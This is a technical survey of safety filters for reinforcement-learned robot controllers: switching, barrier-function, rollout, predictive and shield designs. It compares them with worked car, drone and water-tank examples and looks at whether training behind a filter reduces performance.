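Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter has the same three parts. A monitor checks whether a proposed input is safe, and an intervention rule determines what happens if it is not. Both rely on a fallback policy, a controller that can keep the system safe without the learned one. In the F-16, the monitor detected the coming collision and the intervention rule switched control to the fallback, which rolled the aircraft and pulled up.

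The monitor approves an input only if the fallback could still keep the system safe starting from the next state. If the fallback can handle the initial state and the filter lets through only approved inputs, the fallback can also handle every later state. The system therefore never enters the failure set F, whatever the learned controller proposes. The fallback must remain available, though it may never take over.

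This arrangement separates safety from performance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after retraining. A perfect filter would change an input only if that input could take the state out of the maximal safe set Ω*. Hsu and colleagues show that the best policy behind such a filter performs as well as any safe policy can. But a perfect filter requires Ω*, which nobody can compute for most robots, so the practical filters below all fall short of this ideal in some way.

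### Switching at the edge of the safe set

The simplest intervention rule is a switch. Engineers developed one, called Simplex, in the 1990s for industrial plants whose control software might contain faults. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it, an advanced controller normally runs the plant, and a decision module hands control to a simpler baseline controller when necessary. Engineers certify only the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. The module can also return control to the advanced controller, which it does in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) once the system is safe and stable again.

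Simplex leaves open where exactly to switch. The safety value function V supplies the least restrictive answer:

- apply u_des if V(f(x, u_des, w)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance w that the model allows
- otherwise apply the safest input, the one that keeps V highest in the worst case

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the filter runs ten times a second, and the learned controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². At 43 metres from the wall, a tenth of a second of acceleration would leave the car 41.0 metres away at 20.2 m/s. It could then stop in 40.8 metres, so the filter lets it accelerate. At 42 metres, the same action would leave only 40.0 metres, so the filter brakes fully. The car goes from accelerating to full braking within a metre. Engineers look for gentler rules to avoid such sudden changes.

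### Choosing the nearest safe input

A barrier function h allows the filter to intervene gradually. The control barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, and the filter looks for the input that meets this limit and is closest to the proposed one:

minimise |u − u_des|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

For most machines, the input u enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is a linear inequality in u. Minimising a squared distance under linear inequalities is a quadratic program, which standard software solves in a fraction of a control cycle.

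For the car, let u be the acceleration, so that full braking is u = −5. With h = p − v²/10 and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition is −v − vu/5 ≥ −0.5h. Solving for u gives

u ≤ 2.5h/v − 5

There is only one input, so the filter applies the lower of u_des and this limit. The table compares this filter with the switching filter for a car at 20 m/s whose learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

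| Distance to wall | h | Highest u the barrier condition allows | Barrier filter applies | Switching filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 60 m | 20 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The barrier filter brakes smoothly but intervenes much earlier. At 60 metres it requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s², even though the car could safely accelerate for a little longer. A larger factor in α would delay the intervention and make the later braking harsher.

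With several inputs, the quadratic program changes the learned controller's command only as much as the safety constraint requires. Suppose a drone can set its velocity directly and is two metres west of a wall. With h equal to the distance to the wall and the same α, it may approach the wall at no more than 1 m/s. If the learned controller outputs 3 m/s east and 4 m/s north, the nearest allowed velocity is 1 m/s east and 4 m/s north. A switching filter that stopped the drone would also discard the harmless northward command.

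The program has a solution only if some permitted input satisfies the condition, so h must take the machine's limits into account.

### Simulating the fallback

In a third approach, which requires neither V nor a formula for h, the filter simulates the proposed action for one step and then simulates the fallback policy. The filter accepts the action if the fallback brings the system safely to a set Ω where it can stay for ever. For a car, the fallback might be full braking and Ω the set of states in which the car stands still in front of the wall. The simulation then reproduces the decisions at 42 and 43 metres without anyone calculating the stopping distance.

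Bastani (2019) introduced this method as model predictive shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. The simulation has to cover only the robot's current state and the obstacles it can see, whereas proofs made in advance have to cover every state and every arrangement of obstacles, which quickly becomes impossible. Bastani assumes that the robot knows where the obstacles are and that its model is exact.

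The proof that the fallback stays available is short. Call a state recoverable if the fallback, starting there, reaches Ω within N steps without entering F. Suppose the present state is recoverable. There are two cases:

- The filter accepts the proposed action. It has then already checked that the next state is recoverable.
- The filter applies the fallback. The next state lies on the path that the fallback takes from the present state to Ω, so the rest of that path leads from the next state to Ω in at most N − 1 steps. If the system is already in Ω, the fallback keeps it there.

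The next state is recoverable in both cases, so the same argument applies to every later state. No recoverable state belongs to F, so a system that starts in a recoverable state never fails.

The proof relies only on what the simulation has checked about the fallback, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. Bastani splits it into two policies. A recovery policy, which reinforcement learning can train, tries to bring the robot to rest, and a second policy keeps it there. Only the second needs a proof in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, make the same change to Simplex by replacing certification of the baseline controller with checks at run time. In their simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe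 commands.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. The learned controller kept the pole within its limit in runs of 200 steps, the length it had trained on. In runs of 1,000 steps it moved the cart well but was almost never safe. With the filter, the pole stayed within its limit in every test at both lengths, though in the short runs the cart covered less distance than without it.

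The method's weakest assumption is that the model is exact. If the disturbance w can vary, the simulation has to cover every state the system might reach. For a car whose brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the fallback from 20 m/s stops it 40 to 50 metres ahead, and that whole range must lie in front of the wall. Finding all the reachable states can take a lot of computation, so some filters estimate probabilities instead. Hsu and colleagues describe one that simulates the fallback under many randomly drawn disturbances.

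*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model that is learned from data and estimates its uncertainty. The filter accepts an action if the fallback controller is likely enough to recover afterwards, and the sum of the risks at each step is an upper limit on the risk of the whole run. An hour-long run at ten steps a second has 36,000 checks, so limiting the total risk to 1 per cent means allowing each check a risk of about one in 3.6 million. To support a probability that small, the learned model has to be accurate far into the tails of its predictions.

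### Backup barrier functions

Model predictive shielding is still a switch. Backup barrier functions combine the simulated fallback with the quadratic program so that the filter can intervene gradually. As when engineers build a barrier function from an evasive manoeuvre, the filter simulates the fallback for T seconds and takes the smallest margin, but it also checks that the fallback ends inside Ω:

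h(x) = min{ smallest margin along the simulated path, margin inside Ω at time T }

The states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set, which the designer doesn't have to define explicitly. The filter also needs to know how h changes with the state to apply the barrier condition. It can estimate this by repeating the simulation from slightly different starting points, one for each state variable, so a drone with twelve variables needs 13 simulations per cycle, including the original. The fallback always satisfies the barrier condition in the safe set, so the quadratic program has a solution there. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that this holds as long as the fallback respects the machine's input limits and the designer chooses α suitably.

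*Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) applied the method in simulation to an industrial arm with six joints that shares a factory floor with a person. The six joint angles, six joint speeds and time make thirteen state variables, far too many for a grid. The fallback draws the arm back into an upright column that the person cannot enter. The filter assumes that the person may walk in any direction at up to a maximum speed, so the region to avoid grows during the manoeuvre. The filter ran 200 times a second on a desktop computer and kept the arm only just outside that region when a person walked through.

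A computer can check only finitely many points on the simulated path, so Singletary derives a margin that covers the gaps between them. If the filter checks the car's path every 0.1 seconds, every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a check, and at 20 m/s the car travels at most one metre in that time. If the car is at least one metre from the wall at every check, it cannot touch the wall between checks.

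Even this may be difficult to run on small onboard computers. Singletary also describes a version that needs no derivatives. It blends the learned controller's input with the fallback's, giving the fallback a larger share as the margin shrinks. This method kept racing drones inside a virtual boundary at high speed.

### Planning a new fallback at every step

A fixed fallback can be needlessly cautious. Suppose the wall is a parked lorry with a free lane beside it. A filter whose only fallback is braking must intervene 40 metres away at 20 m/s, even if the car could swerve past from 30 metres. A predictive safety filter searches for an escape instead of simulating a fixed one. At each step it plans inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} and solves

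minimise |u₀ − u_des|² subject to

- the model's dynamics and the input limits hold at every step
- no planned state lies in F
- the last planned state lies in a terminal safe set Ω

The filter then applies u₀. If a safe plan can begin with the learned controller's input u_des, u₀ equals u_des and the filter changes nothing. The terminal set can be small and simple because the search also covers every state from which some N-step plan can reach the set. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) developed the idea for linear systems, and *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extended it to nonlinear ones.

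The proof is similar to Bastani's. If the search finds no new plan, the filter still has the rest of the last plan, which reaches Ω in N − 1 steps. If the search fails again, N − 2 steps remain, and so on until the system is in Ω, where a controller known to be safe takes over.

If the model is slightly wrong, the system will drift off the old plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore require later steps of the plan to stay further inside the limits. They tighten the limits at step i by the fraction

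ε_i = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2))/(1 − ρ^(1/2))

where ε sets the size of the margin and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. With the values in their experiment, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits are 2 per cent tighter after one step and 38 per cent tighter after 20. They prove that for each choice of ε there is some size of model error that the filter tolerates with the chosen probability.

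In the experiment, a program learned to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright with a weak motor. The safety limit was an overshoot of five degrees past upright. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging, where the motor could switch off. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts without breaking the limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the program broke the limit.

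### Shields for finite models

Computer scientists developed a similar design, called a shield, using tools they had long used to build controllers automatically from written specifications. A shield's specification is usually a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The formula can express rules about sequences of events as well as forbidden states. For example, one rule in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) forbids an agent from choosing a given action three times in a row.

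*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a water tank that holds 100 litres. A program learns to save heating energy by opening and closing the inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed.

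The shield also needs a finite model of the tank, called an abstraction, that includes everything the real tank might do. A program combines the abstraction and the specification into a game in which the shield sets the valve and an opponent chooses the flows. The program then works backwards from the losing states, as in the toy car example. The game has 602 states, and the resulting rules are easy to check by hand. The valve may not open above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would take the tank from 93 litres to 99. It may not close below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could take the tank from 4 litres to 1.

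A shield can act before or after the learning program chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and if the program ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a safety violation in the abstraction of the environment.

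The abstraction can leave out everything that does not affect safety. In the video game *Seaquest*, a learning program steered a submarine from images of the screen, while the shield used only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board. The shield always brought the submarine up before the oxygen ran out, and the program's performance did not change. For the water tank, two grid worlds and a simulated car, building the shield took two seconds or less. Modeling a car's position and speed precisely would require a much larger safety game, because a finite model has to divide them into cells. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) adds clocks to the model so shields can enforce rules about real time.

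If every action carries some small risk, a strict shield would have to block them all. Probabilistic shields instead estimate the chance that each action will lead to a violation and block those above a limit. If turning left leads to a collision with probability 0.1 per cent and turning right with probability 3 per cent, a limit of 1 per cent blocks only the right turn. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) moves shielding to run time, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses specifications that can change while the system operates.

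If sensors do not reveal the whole state, a shield can track every state that fits the observations and block actions that are unsafe in any of them. This makes the game much larger, since a model with 20 states has about a million possible sets of states. Rollout filters can use the same idea without building a game. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in an unmapped building is safe from collisions with fixed obstacles if it can always stop within the space it has already seen to be free. In fog with 30 metres of visibility, this rule would limit the car to about 17 m/s. Hsu and colleagues also describe a less cautious filter, which lets a robot approach a blind corner if it will detect any hidden vehicle in time to avoid a collision.

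### How the filters compare

Schoellig and colleagues compare filters by how they represent the safe set and when the computation happens. A value function requires a lot of computation in advance but almost none when it is used. A predictive safety filter needs little preparation but must solve an optimisation problem at every step. With nonlinear dynamics, this problem can have several local solutions, so a solver may fail to find a safe plan even when one exists.

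| Filter | Model needed | Computed in advance | Computed at each step | What it permits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-function switch | Dynamics and a bound on w | V on a grid, up to about six variables | V at the next state | Every input that keeps the state in Ω* | Worst case, apart from grid error |
| Barrier quadratic program | Dynamics linear in the input | A valid h | One small quadratic program | Gradually less towards the edge of a set that is usually smaller than Ω* | The state stays in the set if h is valid |
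| Model predictive shielding | A simulator | A fallback and its terminal set | Up to N simulated steps | Actions from which this fallback recovers | Exact if the simulator is, with robust and probabilistic versions |
| Backup barrier function | A simulator, and dynamics linear in the input | A fallback and its terminal set | Several simulations and a quadratic program | Gradually less as the fallback's margin shrinks | As for model predictive shielding |
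| Predictive safety filter | Dynamics and a bound on the model's error | A small terminal set | A search over N-step plans | Actions from which some plan recovers | A chosen probability |
| Shield | A finite abstraction | The solution of a game | One table lookup | Every action that cannot lead to a violation in the abstraction | Worst case within the abstraction |

The best choice of filter depends mostly on the number of variables and the available computing power. For a car that must avoid a wall, the value function is easy to compute and allows the learned controller the most actions. For a robot arm or a drone, a simulated fallback is usually more practical. A shield suits systems whose rules concern a few discrete facts, such as whether a valve is open.

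### What breaks a filter

All these filters depend on a model. If a switching filter assumes braking of 5 m/s² but worn pads deliver only 4, the car hits the wall just as it did under the learned controller alone. The barrier filter can sometimes tolerate this error. If the car passes the 80-metre mark at 20 m/s and the learned controller always accelerates as much as the filter allows, the filter never requires braking of more than about 3.7 m/s², so the worn brakes are sufficient. But the filter's proof does not cover this case, and a car that first came under the filter's control at 45 metres would still crash.

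Model errors can leave a predictive safety filter in a state where neither a new plan nor the rest of the old one works, so it has no input to apply. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation problem that permits constraint violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states from which the original filter works. The system may break its constraints on the way, so the method is better suited to keeping a temperature within limits than to avoiding a wall. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) prevents some failures caused by model errors by requiring an extra margin along the simulated path.

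A shield offers no protection once the real system does something that the abstraction rules out, such as a burst main pushing 5 litres a second into the tank. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, such an event counts as a win for the shield, because otherwise the opponent could always win by breaking the rules.

Late computation is the second danger. Singletary simulated a two-wheeled Segway that had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. The basic backup barrier filter succeeded when it ran 40 times a second, but it failed at 20 times a second and with a delay of 30 milliseconds. A version that allowed for the time between updates and for errors in the estimated state kept the Segway within its limit. If engineers know the delay, the filter can also store the inputs it has already sent, simulate them and check the state the system will be in when the new input arrives.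 With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a system moving at 20 m/s will be six metres further on.

A filter that runs out of time can still respond safely if it has kept a fallback. Bastani's filter rejects an action if the simulation does not finish in time, and a predictive filter can follow its last plan. Neither method works if the filter itself stops running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a plant only from faults in the advanced controller. The plant is unprotected if an operating system fault crashes the decision module or the safety controller.

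A fallback that recovers from too few states leaves the machine safe but can make it useless. Bastani also tested the filter without the recovery policy, so that it accepted only states in which the pole was already under stable control. The pole never fell, but the cart hardly moved. A short simulation has a similar effect. If the filter simulates two seconds ahead and the car must stop within that time, full braking can remove only 10 m/s, so the car can never exceed that speed, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead.

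A longer simulation helps, but it takes more computing time and model errors build up. The other remedy is a better fallback or a larger terminal set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes a region from which the system can reach the original terminal set, then uses that whole region as the new terminal set. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the safe sets of backup barrier functions, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set while the machine is running.

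## Does training under a safety filter cost performance?

A safety filter keeps a machine safe whatever its learned controller proposes, but many researchers suspect that it also makes the controller worse at its task. A controller trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, and one trained with it may learn slowly because many different proposals lead to the same result. In theory, a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. The filters that engineers can build do reduce it, by an amount that depends mostly on how many safe actions they block and how training handles the actions they change.

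### Chattering and rest points

Suppose a drone can set its velocity directly, and its learned controller always commands 3 m/s towards a wall. A switching filter checks the command ten times a second. At 20 centimetres from the wall, the command would carry the drone 30 centimetres, so the filter overrides it and sends the drone away at its top speed, also 3 m/s. A tenth of a second later the drone is 50 centimetres from the wall, where the same command is safe, so the filter allows it and the drone returns to 20 centimetres. This cycle, which engineers call chattering, repeats five times a second.

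A barrier filter changes commands gradually, which avoids the jerking, but it can leave a robot stuck. Suppose a round pillar with a radius of one metre stands between a robot and its target, with its centre three metres from the target. The controller commands 1 m/s for every metre between the robot and the target. When the robot is against the pillar, directly opposite the target and four metres from it, the controller commands 4 m/s straight into the pillar. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the pillar, which here is all of it, so the robot stops.

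A robot slightly to one side of the pillar would normally slide around it. But if the controller corrects sideways errors more than four times as strongly as forward ones, it pulls the robot back behind the pillar faster than the robot can slide away, and the robot stays there permanently. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) derives the conditions under which barrier filters create stable rest points like this one, and shows that they can occur even in a linear system with a single convex obstacle.

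Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) add in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filtered system can also circle forever or drift ever further away, even if the controller alone would always reach its target. They reduce the problem by tuning the controller and the filter together on simulated trajectories. In a two-dimensional example with several elliptical obstacles, the original design had three stable rest points away from the target. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and every trajectory they sampled reached the target. With a single obstacle, this kind of controller always has at least one unstable rest point, but a robot stops there only if it approaches along a specific line.

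Other remedies change only the filter. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) modifies the quadratic program so that no unwanted rest points remain inside the safe set, though some can remain on its boundary. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives rules for choosing a filter's parameters for linear systems.

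These examples all involve a controller designed without a filter in mind. In reinforcement learning, the filter can run during training. A robot that gets stuck behind a pillar then earns little reward, so training favours policies that go round the pillar.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

As noted in the previous section, the best policy behind a perfect filter performs as well as any safe policy can. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to training. An action is safe in this paper if every possible next state lies in the maximal safe set Ω*. A perfect filter φ leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

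They then treat the filter as part of the environment. The learning program proposes u, the machine carries out φ(x, u), and the program receives the resulting reward and next state. Their theorem makes three claims about this filtered environment:

- The system never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the program proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges here.
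- A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on when the machine is in use.

The safety claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. The convergence claim holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, in which some actions happen to have the same effect. To prove the last claim, Oh and colleagues compare two equations. Let J(x) be the highest expected return from state x among policies that take only safe actions, and let J_φ(x) be the highest in the filtered environment:

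J(x) = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γE[J(x′)] }

J_φ(x) = max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γE[J_φ(x′)] }

As u runs through all actions, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe ones, so the two maxima are over the same set of outcomes. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and can accelerate, coast or brake fully. Only full braking is safe, so the filter turns all three commands into full braking, and the best result in the filtered environment is the same as the only safe result. The two equations are therefore identical, and because γ is below 1, they have only one bounded solution, so J and J_φ are equal.

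### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires every run to start in Ω* and the rewards to be bounded. The dynamics and the filter must also stay the same throughout, which rules out brakes that wear and filters that update their model during training.

The most demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect. The same argument works for a filter that enforces a smaller safe set, but then the policy can only match the best policy the filter allows. Suppose a car with a top speed of 20 m/s starts 200 metres from the wall and must stop there. With full braking over the last 40 metres, it arrives after 12 seconds. A filter that enforces the gentle-braking set p ≥ v²/4 makes it start braking at 100 metres, so the trip takes 15 seconds however long the policy trains.

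Some systems have no perfect filter. If a model describes wind with a bell curve, gusts of any strength are possible. From any state, a strong enough gust could blow a drone into a wall, so no action is safe and Ω* is empty. The theorem can apply only if the model limits the wind's strength.

The claim about convergence depends on what researchers can prove about the learning algorithm. They have proved convergence for some methods, for example Q-learning with a table, which stores an estimated return for every state and action. Most robots use neural networks, which generally lack such proofs. The theorem also does not cover how long training will take, and Oh and colleagues leave that question open.

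### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the two-wheeled Car robot on the Goal and Circle tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In both tasks the robot had to stay inside a square wall, and in Goal it also had to avoid four pillars. The robot's sensors return 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, which is too many to compute a safety value function on a grid, so they trained an approximate one in the simulator, along with a fallback policy.

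They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter overrides an action if the learned value function rates it as unsafe. The rollout filter simulates the action and then up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action only if the robot nearly stops without a violation. They trained policies behind each filter with SAC, a popular learning algorithm, and compared them with CPO, which limits expected cost, and with unfiltered SAC, where a run ended at the first violation.

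The rollout filter had no violations on either task in any of five training runs. The value-based filter had some because its value function was only approximate, but it had fewer than CPO or plain SAC. On Goal, both filtered policies matched plain SAC's return, while CPO earned much less in the same 100,000 steps and caught up only with longer training. On Circle, the policy trained behind the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the highest return, higher even than CPO's after much longer training. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing unproductive crashes, since the fastest laps take the robot close to the wall. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter had fewer crashes to remove.

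These results fit the theorem but test it only loosely, because nobody has shown that either filter is close to perfect. The violation counts also leave out the fallback's training, which took 2 million simulated steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies took. The comparison with CPO is uneven because CPO's networks had 64 units per layer and the others had 256.

### In the environment or in the policy

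Engineers can add a filter to the training process in two places. If they put it in the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, the learning algorithm doesn't need to change. If they put it in the policy, as the last layer of the neural network, the algorithm can calculate how each change to the network affects the filtered action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared these options for filters that choose the nearest safe action. They proved that both options have the same best achievable return, but training can go very differently.

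The difficulty in both cases is that many commands have the same effect. The drone from the previous section is two metres west of a wall, and its barrier filter limits its eastward speed to 1 m/s, so commands of 2, 3 and 10 m/s east all produce 1 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the best speed is 0.5 m/s, a policy that commands 3 m/s gets no signal that it should slow down, because a command of 2.9 m/s has the same result. It can still learn to fly further north or south, since the filter doesn't change that part of the command.

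Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return of each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic would predict the same return for every speed above 1 m/s, so there would be no direction in which to adjust the policy. Real critics make errors, which often leave a slight slope in the predictions that moves the policy back towards safe commands. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates the effect of the eastward command exactly and always gets zero.

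The problem is less severe for a policy that picks actions at random around a preferred one, because some of its commands fall below 1 m/s and their results show that slower is better. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, for one common family of algorithms that train such policies, every training update is the same in both placements.

They tested the filter both in the environment and in the policy, on balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering past obstacles and controlling a building's heating. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum. With the filter in the policy, several training runs never converged.

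The usual remedy is a penalty for the filter's corrections, such as w|u − φ(x, u)|². If the policy commands 3 m/s and the filter reduces this to 1 m/s, the penalty is 4w, so the policy learns to command lower speeds. In principle this doesn't reduce performance, because the best safe policy can propose only actions that the filter leaves unchanged, and so avoid the penalty. But a policy that picks actions at random sometimes crosses the limit by accident, so a penalty pushes its preferred action further from the limit than necessary. In the experiments, a large w could greatly reduce performance on the pendulum, and with A2C, an algorithm that picks actions at random, every remedy slightly reduced performance on the obstacle task.

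With suitable remedies, putting the filter in the policy worked at least as well as putting it in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Markgraf and colleagues therefore treat the filter in the environment as a strong default. In an earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that replacing actions with the nearest safe ones generally disrupts Q-learning. They also found a simple alternative that avoids the problem, and corrections for algorithms that adjust the policy directly.

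### PS2-RL

The theorem suggests training behind the most permissive filter available. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) do this in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* by training the filter's fallback before the task policy. Their method, PS2-RL, uses a backup barrier function, which simulates the fallback and checks that it brings the system safely into a small set. A better fallback can recover from more states, so the filter blocks fewer actions.

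The small set contains states close to a point of balance, such as a drone hovering at two metres, and a simple linear controller provably keeps the system inside the set. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to reach this set from elsewhere. The reward is β^N if the policy arrives safely after N steps and zero if it fails, where β is slightly below 1. For the drone, β is 0.99 and there are 50 steps a second, so the reward is 0.61 for arriving after one second and 0.37 after two. As in model predictive shielding, the learned part of the fallback needs no proof of its own.

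In the second phase, Yun and colleagues freeze the fallback and add the resulting filter to the task policy as a fixed last layer. They then train only the task policy, calculating each update through that layer. For the drone, the layer solves a quadratic program with four unknowns and 110 inequalities at each control step. Each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics card, well within the 20 milliseconds available.

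PS2-RL was tested in simulation on two tasks whose reference paths leave the safe set by design. In the first, a simple vehicle tracks a path that weaves 2.5 metres to either side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the second, a drone with ten state variables tracks a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but it must stay below a ceiling of 3 metres. Neither reward penalises violations, so the best unfiltered policy would follow the path out of the safe set.

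The comparison includes model predictive shielding and CBF-RL, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CBF-RL*. Yun and colleagues implemented CBF-RL with their own barrier functions and a filter that stayed on, and they added the predictive shield only after training. They trained each method ten times and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes. The errors in the tables are root-mean-square values, averaged over the middle half of the ten training runs.

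Lane keeping:

| Method | Sideways error (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Heading error (rad) | Safe episodes | Worst violation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 100% | 0 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 100% | 0 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 97.8% | 0.67 |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 | 3.71 | 0.23 | 100% | 0 |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 100% | 0 |
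| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 | 2.14 | 0.19 | 1.8% | 8.12 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 30.0% | 1.03 |
| CPO | 2.51 | 4.44 | 0.27 | 64.2% | 76.94 |

Drone loop:

| Method | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | Attitude error (rad) | Safe episodes | Worst violation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 100% | 0 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 1.34 | 1.69 | 0.78 | 100% | 0 |
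| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 | 4.07 | 1.38 | 100% | 0 |
| CBF-RL | 3.71 | 5.27 | 2.02 | 100% | 0 |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.14 | 2.24 | 1.54 | 99.9% | 0.004 |
| SAC, low penalty | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.15 | 47.3% | 0.62 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.94 | 4.30 | 2.12 | 58.6% | 1.79 |
| CPO | 10.62 | 11.55 | 2.17 | 70.0% | 2.41 |

The two versions of PS2-RL show how much a restrictive filter reduces performance. On the drone task, the hand-designed fallback could recover from 60 per cent of the states that mattered for the loop, and the learned one from 84 per cent. Near the ceiling, the figures were 36 and 69 per cent. The learned fallback also cut the position error by more than half. On the lane task, a vehicle that stays within the limits cannot get its sideways error below about 0.35 metres, because the path leaves the lane. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres is therefore fairly close to the best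 possible. In a separate test that gave the fallback three seconds instead of one, it could recover from 98 per cent of the maximal safe set at a speed of 5 m/s.

CPO's drone was safe in 70.0 per cent of episodes but strayed more than ten metres from a loop three metres wide. The ground did not count as an obstacle, so a drone that fell to the ground could still be counted as safe. CBF-RL made large errors on the loop because the barrier function that Yun and colleagues gave it could limit the drone's thrust but not its rotation. They attribute model predictive shielding's rare safety violations in the lane to chattering. SAC with a high penalty was almost perfectly safe on both tasks, but it tracked the paths less accurately than PS2-RL with a learned fallback and had no proof of safety.

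PS2-RL's proof requires dynamics that are known and deterministic, with no wind, sensor noise or model error. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on a real machine. In training, the drone started only in states from which the fallback could recover. The results therefore show how well a policy can perform behind a good filter when an accurate model is already available, and that model is often the hardest part to obtain.

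To find out whether the second phase of training was necessary, Yun and colleagues took a drone policy trained with no safety measures and added the filter afterwards. The filtered policy was safe in every episode, but training through the filter reduced errors by 41 to 45 per cent compared with adding it afterwards. The test used only the most accurate of the ten trained policies. The policy trained through the filter had also started from the unfiltered one, so some of the gain may come from extra training. Yun and colleagues did not train a policy with the same filter in the environment, so the test doesn't show that the filter belongs in the policy.

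### Can the filter come off after training?

When Yun and colleagues switched off the trained drone's safety filter, it flew above the ceiling in every episode. It exceeded the limit by 49 centimetres on average, close to the 50 centimetres by which the reference loop exceeds it. The network had apparently learned to command the full loop and rely on the filter to keep the drone below the ceiling.

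Yang and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a safety filter in simulation, then ran it in the real world without one. It steered round obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre-high steps, where a policy trained without their method stumbled.

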